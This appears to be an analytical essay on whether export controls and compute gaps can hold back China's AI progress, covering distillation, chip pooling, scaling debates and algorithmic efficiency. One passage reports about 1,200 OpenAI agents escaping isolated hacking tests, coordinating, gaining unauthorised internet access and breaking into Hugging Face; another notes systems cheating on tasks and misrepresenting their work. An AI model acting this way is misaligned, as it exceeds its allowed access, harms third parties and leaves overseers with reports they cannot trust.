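The US companies have begun to make distillation harder, and the early results suggest that Chinese developers depend on it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, relays a Reuters report that new safeguards had slowed Moonshot's work and that Moonshot responded by switching to models from Google and Meta. Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, and one source partly blamed the safeguards. The reports rest on a few unnamed people. New US limits on renting chips abroad also took effect in the same month, so it is hard to separate their effect from that of the safeguards. Moonshot's switch also shows that blocking distillation works poorly unless all the leading companies do it.

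Losing a threefold gain from distillation would lengthen a lag of four to eight months to about nine to fourteen. Anthropic thinks the US could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped distillation and also closed the loopholes through which Chinese companies get chips. Anthropic has a stake in this, since it competes with these companies and says they copy its models. The lower end of its range is plausible given the estimate above. At current growth rates, a 24-month lead would require the leader to have 100 to 225 times as much effective compute. Chips alone wouldn't provide that, so the leader would also need much better algorithms.

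Leading laboratories might also keep their best models to themselves. Anthropic did this in part in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected partners. Five months later, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Withholding the model evidently didn't prevent this, but Z.ai could still learn from other American models. The security agencies say it had distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

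If every leading company held its models back for six months, a follower that relied on their outputs would fall six months further behind, but it could then advance at the leaders' pace again. Only a delay that kept growing, or an end to releases, would slow it permanently. Leaders have a strong reason to avoid both, because revenue from customers helps pay for their chips.

Faster research inside the leading laboratories is probably the greatest danger to this strategy. Epoch AI notes that these laboratories can run more copies of the best AI researchers, which could widen the gap in ability even if the compute gap stayed the same. If automation tripled the leader's pace and the follower stayed seven months behind by copying everything, those seven months would contain as much progress as 21 months do today. The gap in effective compute would rise from four- or fivefold to between 56- and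 114-fold. While the follower spent three months on a training run, the leader would make as much progress as it now makes in nine months.

Even staying seven months behind would be difficult. If the leader kept its best automated researchers for internal use, the follower could neither train its own models on their outputs nor pay to use them. Algorithms might still leak, though the AI Futures Project expects both countries to tighten security sharply. It doubts that they can stop leaks entirely, since a laboratory that isolated its human researchers and took away their phones would lose many of them.

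Anthropic argues that automated research would make an advantage in computing power compound. A follower cut off from the leader would have to rely on what its own automated researchers could achieve with the chips it had.

### Pooling a country's chips

A government could instead reduce the gap between developers by gathering its country's chips into one project. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the US had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and expected these shares to hold through 2027. Individual companies had far less than their countries' totals, with Google at about 15% of the world's chips, OpenAI at 5–10% and DeepSeek at barely 1%.

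In the AI 2027 scenario, China starts to concentrate its compute in 2026 and puts two-thirds of it, or 10% of the world's total, into one national effort. American compute stays divided, and the leading US project has 15–20% of the world's total. That is only 1.5 to 2 times as much as the Chinese effort has, which gives a lag of two to four months under the lag formula. In the scenario, China stays three to six months behind through 2028.

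The AI Futures Project expects the US to keep its lead. Its scenario already assumes fast centralisation in China, almost none in the US and continued weak enforcement of export controls, and changing any of these assumptions would widen the gap. Better algorithms are unlikely to let China catch up, because ideas leak in both directions and the US is probably ahead anyway. The group also doesn't think a larger pool of talent would be enough. It models a laboratory with a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best humans, and finds that progress becomes only 25 times as fast because experiments hold it back. A Chinese advantage of two to four times in talent would therefore make little difference.

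The figure for China's share now looks too high. China had about 9% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, so pooling the same proportion of it would give a project 6% of the world total. A US project with 15–20% would have 2.5 to 3.3 times as much, and the Chinese project would lag by four to six months, close to the lag already measured. Pooling would still give a developer with 1% of the world's compute six times as much, equivalent to eight or nine months of progress. But a country can make that gain only once, and its other developers would have few chips left to pursue their own ideas.

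In November 2026, Moonshot and Z.ai showed no sign of the concentration that the scenario expected to begin that year. According to Constantin, Moonshot was trying to rent capacity in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers, while Z.ai had partly switched on its own data centre with Chinese chips. The US could also respond to a Chinese pool with one of its own. If each country put all its chips into a single project, the ratio between them would again be eight or nine to one, and the lag would be about ten months.

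## The dispute over whether current deep learning can reach human-level intelligence

Every estimate so far of how fast a country could advance assumes that more effective compute keeps producing more capable AI. Many prominent researchers doubt this. They think today's deep learning, which trains a large neural network mostly on text and then on tasks with checkable answers, will stall below human level no matter how much compute is used. If they are right, automated researchers would be refining a method with little room left to improve, and AI would keep advancing only if humans or machines found a new method to replace it.

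The two sides often address different questions, because automating AI research doesn't require AI that matches people at everything. A system that can't drive a car might still design better training methods. AI research also suits current deep learning unusually well. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents can change a training method, see the result quickly and keep what works, whereas progress in biology may depend on slower and noisier feedback. The most relevant objections are therefore those that apply to AI research.

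### The case for scaling

People who expect current deep learning to reach human-level intelligence point to its record. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, more compute, power and data have consistently led to better performance. Loss falls smoothly as training runs grow, and scores on tests of ability tend to rise. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) found that scores on two benchmarks rose with training compute, and that newer models beat older ones trained with the same compute. The analysis left out many of the best models, such as OpenAI's o1, because there were no compute estimates for them.

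The Epoch Capabilities Index is a broader measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind it. The method estimates the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together, so it can place old, easy tests and new, hard ones on a single scale. It assumes nothing about training compute, yet the best models' scores have risen almost linearly over time. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year over the same period, so the index has also risen almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, a tenfold increase in training compute has corresponded to a gain of 20 points. A tenfold increase in effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, has corresponded to a gain of 12 to 14 points.

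This is weaker evidence than a scaling law, because anything that grew exponentially over the same years would produce the same straight line. The 22-point gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, equal to about a year and a half of frontier progress, came from work done after pretraining. People who believe in scaling can reasonably count that gap as evidence for their view, since developers found a second kind of training to scale up before the first stopped producing gains.

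In this second kind, reinforcement learning, a program can check the model's attempts and reward the successful ones. Nobody has to supply a worked solution, so the model can in principle go beyond what people know, as has already happened in mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem about networks, by July 2026. In October the company released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

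The most striking result in computer security was an accident. Chan and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, each supposed to complete hacking tests in isolation, coordinated over a makeshift message board, got unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents worked together at length against a real company's defences.

### Data, and learning on the job

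In early 2025, 76% of respondents to a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's panel on the future of AI research thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AI with general human-level ability. Most of the results above came later, so the survey is a poor guide to what the same people would say now. The question also wasn't about automating AI research.

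Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, still considers large language models essentially a dead end, and in a talk reported by Brown University (2026) he called the industry's bet on them "complete BS". His argument is partly about data. He calculates that a large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet, according to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). At three bytes each, that is somewhat under 100 terabytes. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries around two megabytes a second, for a total of about 115 terabytes. LeCun concludes that text alone can never be enough for human-level intelligence, because a small child has already taken in as much data as the largest models, and has seen the physical world.

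By LeCun's count, a child needs as much data as a model but gets a richer kind, so his calculation doesn't show that models learn inefficiently. Raw visual data is also very repetitive, and children born blind grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else. By Davidson and colleagues' much lower count, of 10^9 pieces of information in thirty years, people need 20,000 to 30,000 times less data than a language model. The two counts are so far apart that it's hard to rely much on either.

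The ARC-AGI tests, devised by the researcher François Chollet, measure learning efficiency more directly. ARC Prize, which runs them, would call a system artificial general intelligence (AGI) only if it could learn everything people can, at least as efficiently. ARC-AGI-2 consists of unfamiliar visual puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the puzzles and games.

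*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 contest rose from 24% to 91% in a year. ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, and by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on it in one test setup. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. This result counts against the prediction that language models would fail at learning new things quickly. People who made that prediction can fairly answer that the games are small, turn-based worlds, and that the model was trained on trillions of tokens before it played the first one.

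LeCun's favourite example, learning to drive, has held up better. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that LeCun pointed out in Seoul in October that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. No company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere. LeCun accepts that language models do well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. This matters a great deal for automated AI research, which consists largely of both.

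A related objection is that models don't learn on the job. Someone who spends a year in a laboratory gets better at its particular problems, but a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it can carry over only what fits in its notes or in the text it can read at once. Better ways of keeping a record of earlier work can help a lot. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% in a setup that preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two changes enabled GPT-5.6 Sol to complete all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

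*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an even simpler version. Each agent tests guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of moves. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files, which it can consult after its working memory fills up. The system scored 76% on ARC-AGI-3 in nine hours on a single graphics card, without training on the test games.

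All of these tasks last hours, so they don't test whether notes would be enough for a year-long research programme, in which most of what a person learns is hard to write down. If notes weren't enough, a developer could train each new model on the records of its predecessors' work, but a country short of training compute could do that less often.

### Tasks that nobody can check

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of deep learning, wrote *“Math is hard” — if you are an LLM* (2023) about a two-billion-parameter model that still made mistakes in multiplication after training on 50 million arithmetic examples. In the subtitle, he claimed that language models "still don't truly understand multiplication", no matter how much data they get. The essay was a very poor guide to what such systems would achieve in mathematics, though perhaps they still don't understand multiplication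 in some sense of "understand".

Marcus's newer objection is harder to dismiss. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), he writes that the system behind the October results might be a real step towards AGI, or might only be a clever use of synthetic data and Lean, a program that checks proofs, "with no generality whatsoever". OpenAI hadn't disclosed the method, the training or the failure rate. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) gives partial information about the failure rate. The model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and made progress on around 9% of them. That is a very high rate for open research problems, but it doesn't show whether the system's abilities are general.

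Chan and colleagues also regard this as the key question about data. They expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress, so models will increasingly have to learn from their own attempts. That works well when a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. It is still unclear how far the resulting skill carries over to tasks that can't be checked quickly.

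A program can check some results in AI research, such as whether a new optimiser lowers the loss, but not whether a research direction is worth two years of a laboratory's time. Fortune (2026) reported a similar argument from Davos, that inventing important new conjectures is "much harder" than solving existing ones. Automated researchers might therefore become excellent at tasks with measurable results but remain mediocre at choosing which questions to pursue. Chan and colleagues cite some evidence against this, from work in which AI was more accurate than experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. But those predictions concerned ideas that people had already thought of.

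The other objection that still stands is that models are unreliable. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, accepts that a case can be made that they are becoming more reliable, but doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the money invested in them. In December Marcus told an audience in Dubai that AGI won't arrive in 2027, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü* (2026). Much of this case is about profits, which have little bearing on whether AI can do research, but errors do matter. Chan and colleagues report that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. An automated researcher that falsely reports success can lead a laboratory to run weeks of useless experiments, which do the most harm in a country with few chips.

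The results of 2026 have made it much more likely that current deep learning can automate most of AI research. They provide less evidence about whether it can produce AI that matches people in the physical world, or in work where nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one until years later.

### If scaling is enough

If the present approach can reach human level with more scale, the side with more chips gains most. Suppose a country's training compute stays flat while its algorithms become two to three times as efficient each year. On the index's recent trend, its best model would gain four to six points a year, less than half the frontier's 14. Those gains would continue for as long as its researchers kept finding better algorithms.

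A shortage of text would somewhat narrow the gap between the leader and a country with less compute. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, LeCun's 30 trillion tokens would support a model with 1.5 trillion parameters, which takes about 2.7 × 10^26 operations to train. That is roughly half the compute used to train Grok 4, and 90,000 H100s could do it in three months. A country with 1% of the world's chips would need fewer than half of its chips for this. If models could learn only from human-written text, compute beyond this level would help the leader fairly little. The leader's main advantage comes from data that models generate for themselves, because every attempt at a problem uses inference compute.

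If deep learning stalls instead, and nobody finds a successor, a country with few chips would catch up, as it would if software reached its ultimate limits. At recent growth rates, a follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute would reach the point where progress stalled about a year after the leader, or later if its growth depended on algorithms alone. This might be the best available outcome for a government that worries more about its rival's AI than about its own.

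### If AI needs a new approach

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make brain-like AI safe, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that a successor to today's methods might need very little compute. Byrnes thinks language models are the wrong class of algorithm and will never, for example, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. Byrnes reasons that some algorithm can do this because people can, and expects researchers to find it eventually. Byrnes calls this algorithm a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

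The main evidence is the brain. The human cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units with a broadly similar structure, and Byrnes regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out knowing almost nothing. Its design has to be compact enough to fit in the genome. That design evolved on the African savannah, yet without further modification it enabled humans to invent farming, science and rocket ships.

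The brain also does all this with little computation by AI developers' standards. Davidson and colleagues put the total for a person's learning years at 10^24 operations, or roughly 10^15 a second for thirty years. The table compares that with some training runs, assuming H100s running at the same efficiency as before.

| Training | Operations | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess for brain-like AI | about 6 × 10^20 | less than 1 |
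| Chinchilla (2022) | 6 × 10^23 | 200 |
| A person's learning years | 10^24 | 330 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 160,000 |

The first row takes literally Byrnes's remark that the new kind of AI would need a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022, with Chinchilla as the example. Byrnes also says that one gaming graphics card should be enough to train such a system from scratch and run it at human speed. These guesses rest on opinions about what the brain is computing, and other people's estimates differ enormously. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes treats the brain's computation as an upper bound, but mentions both Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that the requirement is ridiculously small and a public forecast on Metaculus that it is orders of magnitude larger.

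Export controls would hardly limit training even if it took 10^24 operations, the figure in the row for a person's learning years. The 760 or so H100s that a Chinese company may still rent in a foreign data centre could perform that many in about 40 days. A country with 0.1% of the world's chips could do more than 60 such runs at once.

Chips would still matter afterwards, because they determine how many copies a country can run. If each copy needed one H100, a more powerful chip than Byrnes's gaming card, China's stock at the end of 2025 could run nearly two million copies, and American cloud companies' chips could run 16 million. Two million tireless experts would be enough for most governments, but perhaps not for one competing with a country that had 16 million.

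### The search for a successor

The compute needed to train the finished system doesn't tell us how much it would take to discover its design. Evolution produced the brain's design by testing an immense number of animals over hundreds of millions of years, and the figure of 10^24 covers only one successful individual. A research programme would also need compute for its failed attempts, and a learning algorithm inspired by childhood might look unimpressive until it has been trained for roughly the equivalent of a childhood.

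Suppose one candidate design in 10,000 works, and researchers can identify it only by training each candidate with 10^24 operations. The developer in the earlier examples, with 70,000 H100-equivalents for experiments, could test about 840 a year, so testing them all would take twelve years. A leader with ten times the chips would need a little over a year. But if each test took only 6 × 10^20 operations, the smaller developer could test all 10,000 in less than three days, and would be limited by ideas rather than chips.

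Past discoveries give some support to the view that finding a new approach would take little computing power. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer would have taken about a day on one H100, although that leaves out everything its inventors and their predecessors had tried before. Byrnes thinks the new approach will come from researchers who work with toy models and publish their results openly, and that existing efforts to slow AI barely affect them. Byrnes also admits that these researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars on the problem, and that nobody knows how the cortex works. People who doubt that a much better method exists ask why nobody has found it yet. Byrnes answered in 2025 that simple things can be hard to find, and gave as one example the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved despite a million-dollar prize. AI has since helped to prove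 it. This counts against Byrnes's expectation that language models would be a useful tool in the search for a new approach, much like a search engine, but would not make the discovery themselves.

This disagreement is central to whether automated research could keep a country's AI progress going. If automated researchers can find a successor to deep learning, progress could resume after today's methods stall. Chan and colleagues count new paradigms among the software advances that automation might produce. In a modest sign of such work, the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute says its system discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days, but these are variations within deep learning, as reasoning models were. If Byrnes is right that people will have to make the breakthrough, automated research could stop producing advances before they do. His rough guess is that human-level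 AI will arrive in 5 to 25 years.

The small systems that compete on ARC-AGI give a glimpse of what little compute can do at present. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a program with no neural network at all. It searches for short rules that explain a puzzle, spends 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each one, and solves 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Combined with the best neural system of 2025, it reached 32% in the contest. Frieder's entry scored 87% on four modest graphics cards, but only by running a compressed version of Qwen, a language model with 176 billion parameters that somebody else had already trained at scale. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices and to no single component, which is the opposite of what one would expect if a simple core of intelligence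 were within easy reach. (One puzzle contest is thin evidence about intelligence in general, of course.)

A breakthrough would also change the race between countries. Byrnes thinks that once the new approach does anything impressive, turning it into superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of further work, compared with millions in the AI 2027 scenario. A thousand researchers who could divide 30 person-years perfectly would finish in eleven days, so a follower that normally copies the leader within months would not have time to do so. But the discovery could come from almost anywhere, and Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups could use it once it was public. A country with few chips and many good scientists would therefore have far better odds than in a race decided by the size of data centres.

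### Self-improvement through robots

Many leading Chinese scientists also think that language models are not enough, but they think the missing part is interaction with the physical world. *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (Qian, 2026) describes a widely shared vision of a loop in which a robot acts and a model learns from the result. The model handles images and sound as well as text, so it can perceive the robot's surroundings. A world model, which predicts what will happen after each possible action, helps it choose what to do. Zhang Peng, who runs Z.ai, describes nearly all of this loop. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, argues that self-improvement can't run on static data alone, because such data contains only what people have already expressed.

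Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University sees three stages on the way to AGI, in which AI interacts first with people, then with virtual worlds and finally with the physical world. The heads of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory also consider robots essential. This view has reached China's leadership. Zheng Nanning, a professor whose definition of AGI includes the ability to act in the physical world, briefed the Politburo in April 2025, and the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 lists embodied AI among the routes to explore.

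There is no consensus, though. Andrew Yao, another Turing Award winner, thinks robots are crucial but expects large models to remain the foundation. Z.ai itself treats programming agents as central, and DeepSeek had shown no clear interest in robots when Qian wrote. Others care little about AGI. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, wants China to use AI for practical problems.

Qian thinks China's shortage of chips partly explains this view. If AI that programs its successors were the main route to AGI, the shortage would be a central obstacle, so Chinese researchers have a reason to prefer theories in which factories and robots matter more. But the belief is older than the shortage. Zhang Bo began working on robots of this kind in the 1980s, and LeCun, who has had no trouble raising over a billion dollars in the West, holds much the same view of language models. Qian concludes that the shortage,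 government priorities and sincere conviction have probably developed together.

The chip shortage explains the timing of company decisions better than it explains what scientists believe. Zhou (2026) reports in *The Chip Squeeze Is Real. So Is the Strategic Bet* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax were all found to be recruiting for robotics in the first week of December 2026, two weeks after new US limits on renting chips abroad took effect. Zhou calls the move partly a response to the shortage and partly a bet on China's dense robotics supply chain. Chinese companies are also automating software work much as American ones do. MiniMax said in February that AI wrote 80% of its new code, without mentioning recursive self-improvement. Chinese executives' statements about AGI are therefore a poor guide to how far their laboratories have automated research.

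Training AI through robots would help a compute-limited country only if physical experience turned out to be scarcer than chips. In some ways it is, because robots gather data slowly and at great expense, and what one robot learns doesn't transfer easily to another. Local governments in China have paid for training camps where hundreds of robots practise real tasks, and few countries could match that. But developers often replace missing experience with simulation, which runs on chips. Nvidia's training data for humanoid robots is reportedly more than 90% synthetic.

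American general-purpose models are also getting better at controlling robots without special training. In a simulated test with a two-armed robot, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 65% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra 30%. A researcher at a Chinese robotics laboratory told Zhou that such models can take five minutes to do something a specialised model does in under 30 seconds, and that a robot that fails once in a hundred attempts can still stop a production line. These weaknesses leave room for a country that is good at robotics. But the models' progress suggests that the side with more chips will also be active in robotics while it works on software, and Qian expects the robot loop to close far more slowly than the software one.

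## Whether algorithms keep improving when training runs stop growing

A country can keep improving its AI on a fixed stock of chips only if new methods still help when training runs stay the same size. Most calculations so far assume that a better method multiplies efficiency by the same factor in a small run as in a huge one. If much of the past gain instead came from methods that help more in larger runs, a country whose runs stopped growing would also lose part of its algorithmic progress, and adding more automated researchers might not restore it.

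### Estimates of the yearly rate

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models. It found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold improvement a year, usually rounded to three, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3. The estimate covers only pretraining. It also assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. Ho conceded in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that correcting for this might cut the growth rate to as little as a ninth of the published figure.

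Estimates that include later stages of training are higher. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate a 3.5-fold improvement a year, measuring ability by the length of the software tasks AI can complete. Ho's best guess for the whole process is now tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Part of the increase comes from reasoning models, which early studies found improved results on some tests about as much as ten times the pretraining compute would.

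The estimated growth in efficiency also depends on the test used. According to *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, efficiency grows roughly 2.5- to 3.5-fold a year when measured by loss or by tests of general knowledge and science, but more than tenfold when measured by tests of mathematics and coding.

The highest estimate is about 60-fold a year, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The paper tracks the least compute any model has used to reach each level of ability. This measures how little compute a follower needs to reach a level somebody else has already reached, which is relevant to a country behind the leader but is weak evidence about progress without a leader to follow. Estimates of this type also rest on very few models. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed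 about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over a year, that would be a 240-million-fold improvement.

It is hard to believe that new inventions make algorithms even ten times as efficient each year. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate its methods should be about a million times as efficient. But the two models are built in much the same way. Epoch AI suggests that the data may have improved more than the algorithms did, or that a few old inventions may have become more valuable as training runs grew.

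### Two changes that grew with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines which inventions produced the trend. Ho and colleagues' rate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. In ablation experiments, Gundlach and colleagues swapped one modern component of a small Transformer for an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. They tested optimisers, learning-rate schedules, activation functions, normalisation and ways of encoding word order. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

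The researchers also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the main kind of network used for language before 2017. All the tested changes together, including the switch to the Transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the gains partly overlap. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, raised the total to 76. That left a factor of 290 unexplained.

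This seems to be because these experiments were small. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the Transformer's advantage widened as compute grew. The part of the loss that training can remove fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.067 for the LSTM and −0.093 for the Transformer. With these exponents, cutting that part of the loss by 19% takes ten times the compute with a Transformer and about 24 times with an LSTM. A Transformer without its newer refinements scaled almost as well as a modern one, with an exponent of −0.089, so those refinements help about equally at every size.

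The other scale-dependent change was Chinchilla's balance between model size and data. Under OpenAI's earlier advice, a developer with ten times the compute would have made the model 5.4 times as large but trained it on only 1.9 times as much text. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to Chinchilla's balance made training about 1.2 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 3.7 times as efficient at 1.3 × 10^22, the training-run size they use for 2023.

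When extrapolated to that size, the gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers is a factor of 352, the gain from the Chinchilla correction is 3.7, and the gain from everything else is 2.6. Together these multiply to about 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, which gives every doubling equal weight, the Transformer switch and the Chinchilla correction, both of which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total gain.

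This makes the yearly rate hard to interpret. Suppose developers adopted a mixture-of-experts Transformer and then trained larger versions of it without inventing anything new. Their algorithms would appear to improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind with every increase in size, but would show no improvement compared with an ordinary Transformer.

Measured progress is much slower when compute is held constant. Gundlach and colleagues find that, at 10^16 operations, algorithms may have become only about 20 times as efficient over the whole period, or some 30% a year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), which uses figures from an earlier version of the study, calculates that efficiency doubled every 13 months for runs held at 10^18 operations, compared with every seven months for runs that grew as they did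 in reality. Nearly all of the progress at constant compute comes from the arrival of the Transformer.

The country with a tenth of the leader's training compute would reach the leader's present level in 2.1 years if algorithmic efficiency tripled every year. It would need 3.6 years if efficiency doubled every 13 months, and more than eight if it grew 30% a year. The slower rates describe training runs far smaller than any government would care about, so they are a reason to be cautious about assuming yearly tripling, not a forecast.

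The exact numbers are uncertain. The largest experiments used around 10^17 operations, so the result for 2023 is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Varying the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives a total gain of anywhere from 485 to almost 36,000, although the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of it. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning LSTMs than Transformers, and a better-tuned LSTM might scale better.

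Forethought thinks the study by Gundlach and colleagues may understate how much algorithmic gains depend on scale. The study treats mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain, but two other studies found that the gain grew with compute. One found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning, which probably depends on scale too because a model has to succeed sometimes before there is anything to reward, though nobody has measured this properly.

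### What works in small models

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, asked whether language models could keep improving if compute were frozen. They trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, with and without known improvements. The table shows training efficiency relative to the unimproved model, so a number below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

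| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two changes save memory or computation when a model compares the words in a text, which matters most in large models and long texts. They hurt the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one. Layer normalisation, which stabilises training, and rotary embeddings, which encode word order, helped both models. FlashAttention performs the same arithmetic but moves data around the chip more efficiently, so its benefit doesn't appear in the table. It cut training time by a fifth in the smaller model and by a third in the larger one.

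Sanderson and colleagues conclude that progress could continue on frozen hardware because some improvements are independent of compute. But when the model roughly doubled in size, the combined gain from the changes they classed as independent fell from 3.48 to 1.80. If that is typical, these methods help small models more than large ones, which would benefit a country that can train only small ones. Two sizes are not enough to establish a trend, however, and the runs stopped after 50,000 steps, whereas full training of the standard version takes about 600,000.

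They also estimated the gains from published results. The Transformer gave a gain of 20 to 50 times, mixture-of-experts 7 to 11 times and sparse attention about 5 to 7 times, while layer normalisation and rotary embeddings gave about 1.7 times each. Josephson (2025), a member of the team, attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gains to methods that depend on compute in a summary titled *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* On a logarithmic scale, the share is 86% to 89%, close to the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues found. This agreement is less impressive than it looks because the Transformer dominates both results.

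Sanderson and colleagues' main real-world example is DeepSeek-V3. Its final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s and performed about as well or worse. They take this as evidence that export controls can't stop a country from building models close to the frontier.

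The elevenfold saving is real, but it came from a method that suits large models. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, about an eleventh of the 405 billion that Llama uses. Josephson notes that the most important methods in DeepSeek-V3 work best at scale. The hours also exclude DeepSeek's experiments and whatever it gained from training on American models' outputs. DeepSeek's chief executive said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

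Still, many countries could do a run of that size. A country with 0.1% of the world's chips, about 22,000 H100-equivalents, could repeat it in five or six days if it used them all.

### A ceiling set by the training run

In the usual models, better algorithms can make up for any shortage of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this breaks down if algorithms improve faster for large runs than for small ones. An extreme version of the problem is easy to write down:

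C = min(A, T) × T

C is the model's capability, A is the quality of the algorithms, and T is the training compute, all in arbitrary units. C equals T times the smaller of A and T, so once A exceeds T, better algorithms do not increase capability.

| Algorithms (A) | C with T = 10 | C with T = 100 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 10-fold |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10-fold |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 100-fold |
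| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 100-fold |

Capability stops at 100 when T is 10, however good the algorithms become, but it can reach 10,000 when T is 100. The tenfold gap in compute therefore becomes a hundredfold gap in capability, even if both countries have the same algorithms. The capability gap starts to widen when A passes 10, because the smaller country's training runs can no longer use what its researchers discover.

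At that point, the country should stop using compute for research and use it to train larger models. Doubling T then quadruples C, because the larger run also uses algorithms the country already has. At OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, final runs are 10% to 23% of research compute. A developer with that split could double its largest run two or three times before it ran out of research chips to move.

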